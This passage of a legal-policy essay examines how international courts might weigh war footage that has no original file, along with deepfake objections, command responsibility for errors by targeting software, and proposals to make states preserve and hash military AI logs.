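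The proposal is weaker where the original file is missing, because it lists this among the reasons that may justify closer review. Almost every forwarded clip from a war lacks its original file. If that alone justified closer review, a lawyer could challenge nearly all of these clips by pointing it out, and the requirement would filter out very few challenges. But rejecting the reason outright would be unfair, since the original sometimes does show whether a clip is real.

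The Minab evidence shows how judges might handle such objections. An objector could point out that no outsider is known to have examined the original of Mehr's Tomahawk clip. But the judges would also have a second view of the same impact and satellite images of the damaged clinic, so the original would add little on whether a missile hit the building. The first video from Iran's foreign ministry is more open to challenge, because an objector could argue that the longer version Bellingcat requested might show which building the fourth missile hit.

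A better rule would therefore require the objector to say what the original recording could settle that other evidence cannot. Some cases would still be hard. If one witness filmed a killing, forwarded the clip and then died, and there was no second camera or visible damage, the missing original matters a great deal. The judges should probably give that clip little weight by itself, even though it may well be genuine.

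The rule must also account for who holds the original. Dashti would require little of the defence if the prosecution holds the file. Sometimes the accused's unit holds it, for example when the footage came from a military drone. The court could not make the accused hand it over without threatening the right to silence. But it could refuse to treat the missing original as a reason for doubt if the accused could produce it at any time.

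No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a developed claim that AI made a piece of evidence. The cases so far come from national courts. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, an undated article by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht from before June 2025, mentions two failed attempts to dismiss evidence as fake, one by the defence of Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol, and one by Tesla's side, which suggested in a lawsuit that an interview with Elon Musk might be a deepfake. At that time, the researchers had found no one using the tactic in proceedings about mass atrocities.

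### What mock jurors worried about

The same researchers belong to TRUE, a project that studies trust in footage from ordinary people. In September 2023 it staged a mock trial around a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. According to Swansea University, which hosts the project, the video had appeared on Twitter and Bellingcat had verified it. It reportedly showed a second strike landing while rescuers tried to free someone from the rubble. The defence objected that nobody knew for certain who had filmed it, so that person could not give evidence.

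The mock jurors mostly accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert who explained it. They argued mainly about whether the evidence was strong enough to prove guilt, and deepfakes were not central to their discussions. Some hesitated to rely on a recording whose maker could not testify. Jenkins and colleagues concluded that the biggest concern was whether the source could be trusted.

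The exercise used one video, took place before the recent improvement in generators, and gave the jurors an expert with a clear account. A trial with two experts who disagreed might have gone differently. The ICC also has judges instead of juries. But better detectors would not remove the jurors' worry about the absent witness. That worry matters especially where naming the person who filmed would endanger them.

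### What a court would need besides the footage

Even if a court accepts all the footage as genuine, it must connect the deaths to somebody's decision. For the war crime of attacking civilians, ICC prosecutors must prove that the accused intended to direct the attack at them. If the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no military use, the fact that someone programmed a drone to fly there would be strong evidence of intent, whatever the software did on arrival. The ICC could in principle hear that case, because Ukraine joined the court in 2025. It is unlikely to hear the Minab case, since neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Intent would also be harder to prove there, because the officers who approved the target apparently believed it was a military building. The UN mission called their failure to check reckless, but recklessness probably does not satisfy the ICC's general requirement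 of intent and knowledge.

Commanders can also be guilty under article 28 if they failed to act when they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing crimes. This rule applies only if someone under their command committed a crime. If software mistook a bus for an army lorry and nobody intended to hit civilians, there may be no crime. Prosecutors would then have to show what the commander knew about the weapon when ordering its use.

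| Question for the court | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the software select this object? | System logs, sensor images and the version of the software |
| Did anyone know that it made this kind of mistake? | Test results, fault reports and reviews of earlier strikes |
| What did the person who approved the target examine? | The targeting file, with dated images and a record of when the reviewer opened them |
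| What had the commander learned, and when? | Briefings, messages, legal advice and warnings from staff |

Suppose tests showed that a weapon's software mistook two of every hundred buses for army lorries, and a commander then used the weapon over a road where 500 buses would pass within its view. On average, it would misidentify ten of them. A commander who had read the test report would have known roughly what to expect, while one who had never received it may have known nothing of the risk. Video of a burning bus would not show whether the commander had read the report, or whether an official had withheld it to keep the programme on schedule. If an official had done so, that official's conduct would need investigating too.

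### Duties to keep and disclose military records

Existing law regulates how states behave in war in detail, but rarely specifies what records they must keep. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would break international law, but not to publish the review. Russia and Ukraine are members, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which binds all five, requires states to search for and prosecute people suspected of grave breaches, such as wilful killing. This duty implies that states should keep records, since they can hardly carry it out if they delete the evidence. But the convention does not list which records to keep, and it leaves each state to investigate its own forces.

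Human rights law requires more openness. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, an investigation into a killing by the state must be independent, allow some public scrutiny, and let the victim's family take part. These requirements can apply to airstrikes. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights reviewed Germany's investigation of a strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that a German officer had ordered, and found the investigation adequate. But the convention has never bound the United States, and it stopped binding Russia in September 2022.

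The EU's AI Act, which has the most explicit rule on logs, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically but exempts systems used only for military purposes. Members of the ICC must cooperate when the court requests documents, although they can resist on grounds of national security. Non-member states generally have no such duty.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons would not fill this gap soon. The experts' call for traceable weapons implies keeping logs, but the call is not binding, and states have not agreed to negotiate a treaty. Even a treaty with the same wording could leave the logs with the state's own investigators, and would probably not cover decision-support systems such as Maven.

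States might be more likely to accept a more modest duty. After any credible report of civilian deaths, a state would have to preserve the logs and the targeting file and give their hashes to an outside body within a day or two. The hashes would reveal no secrets, and the state would not have to release the files. But if a court or parliament obtained the files years later, it could check whether anyone had altered them after the state handed over the hashes.
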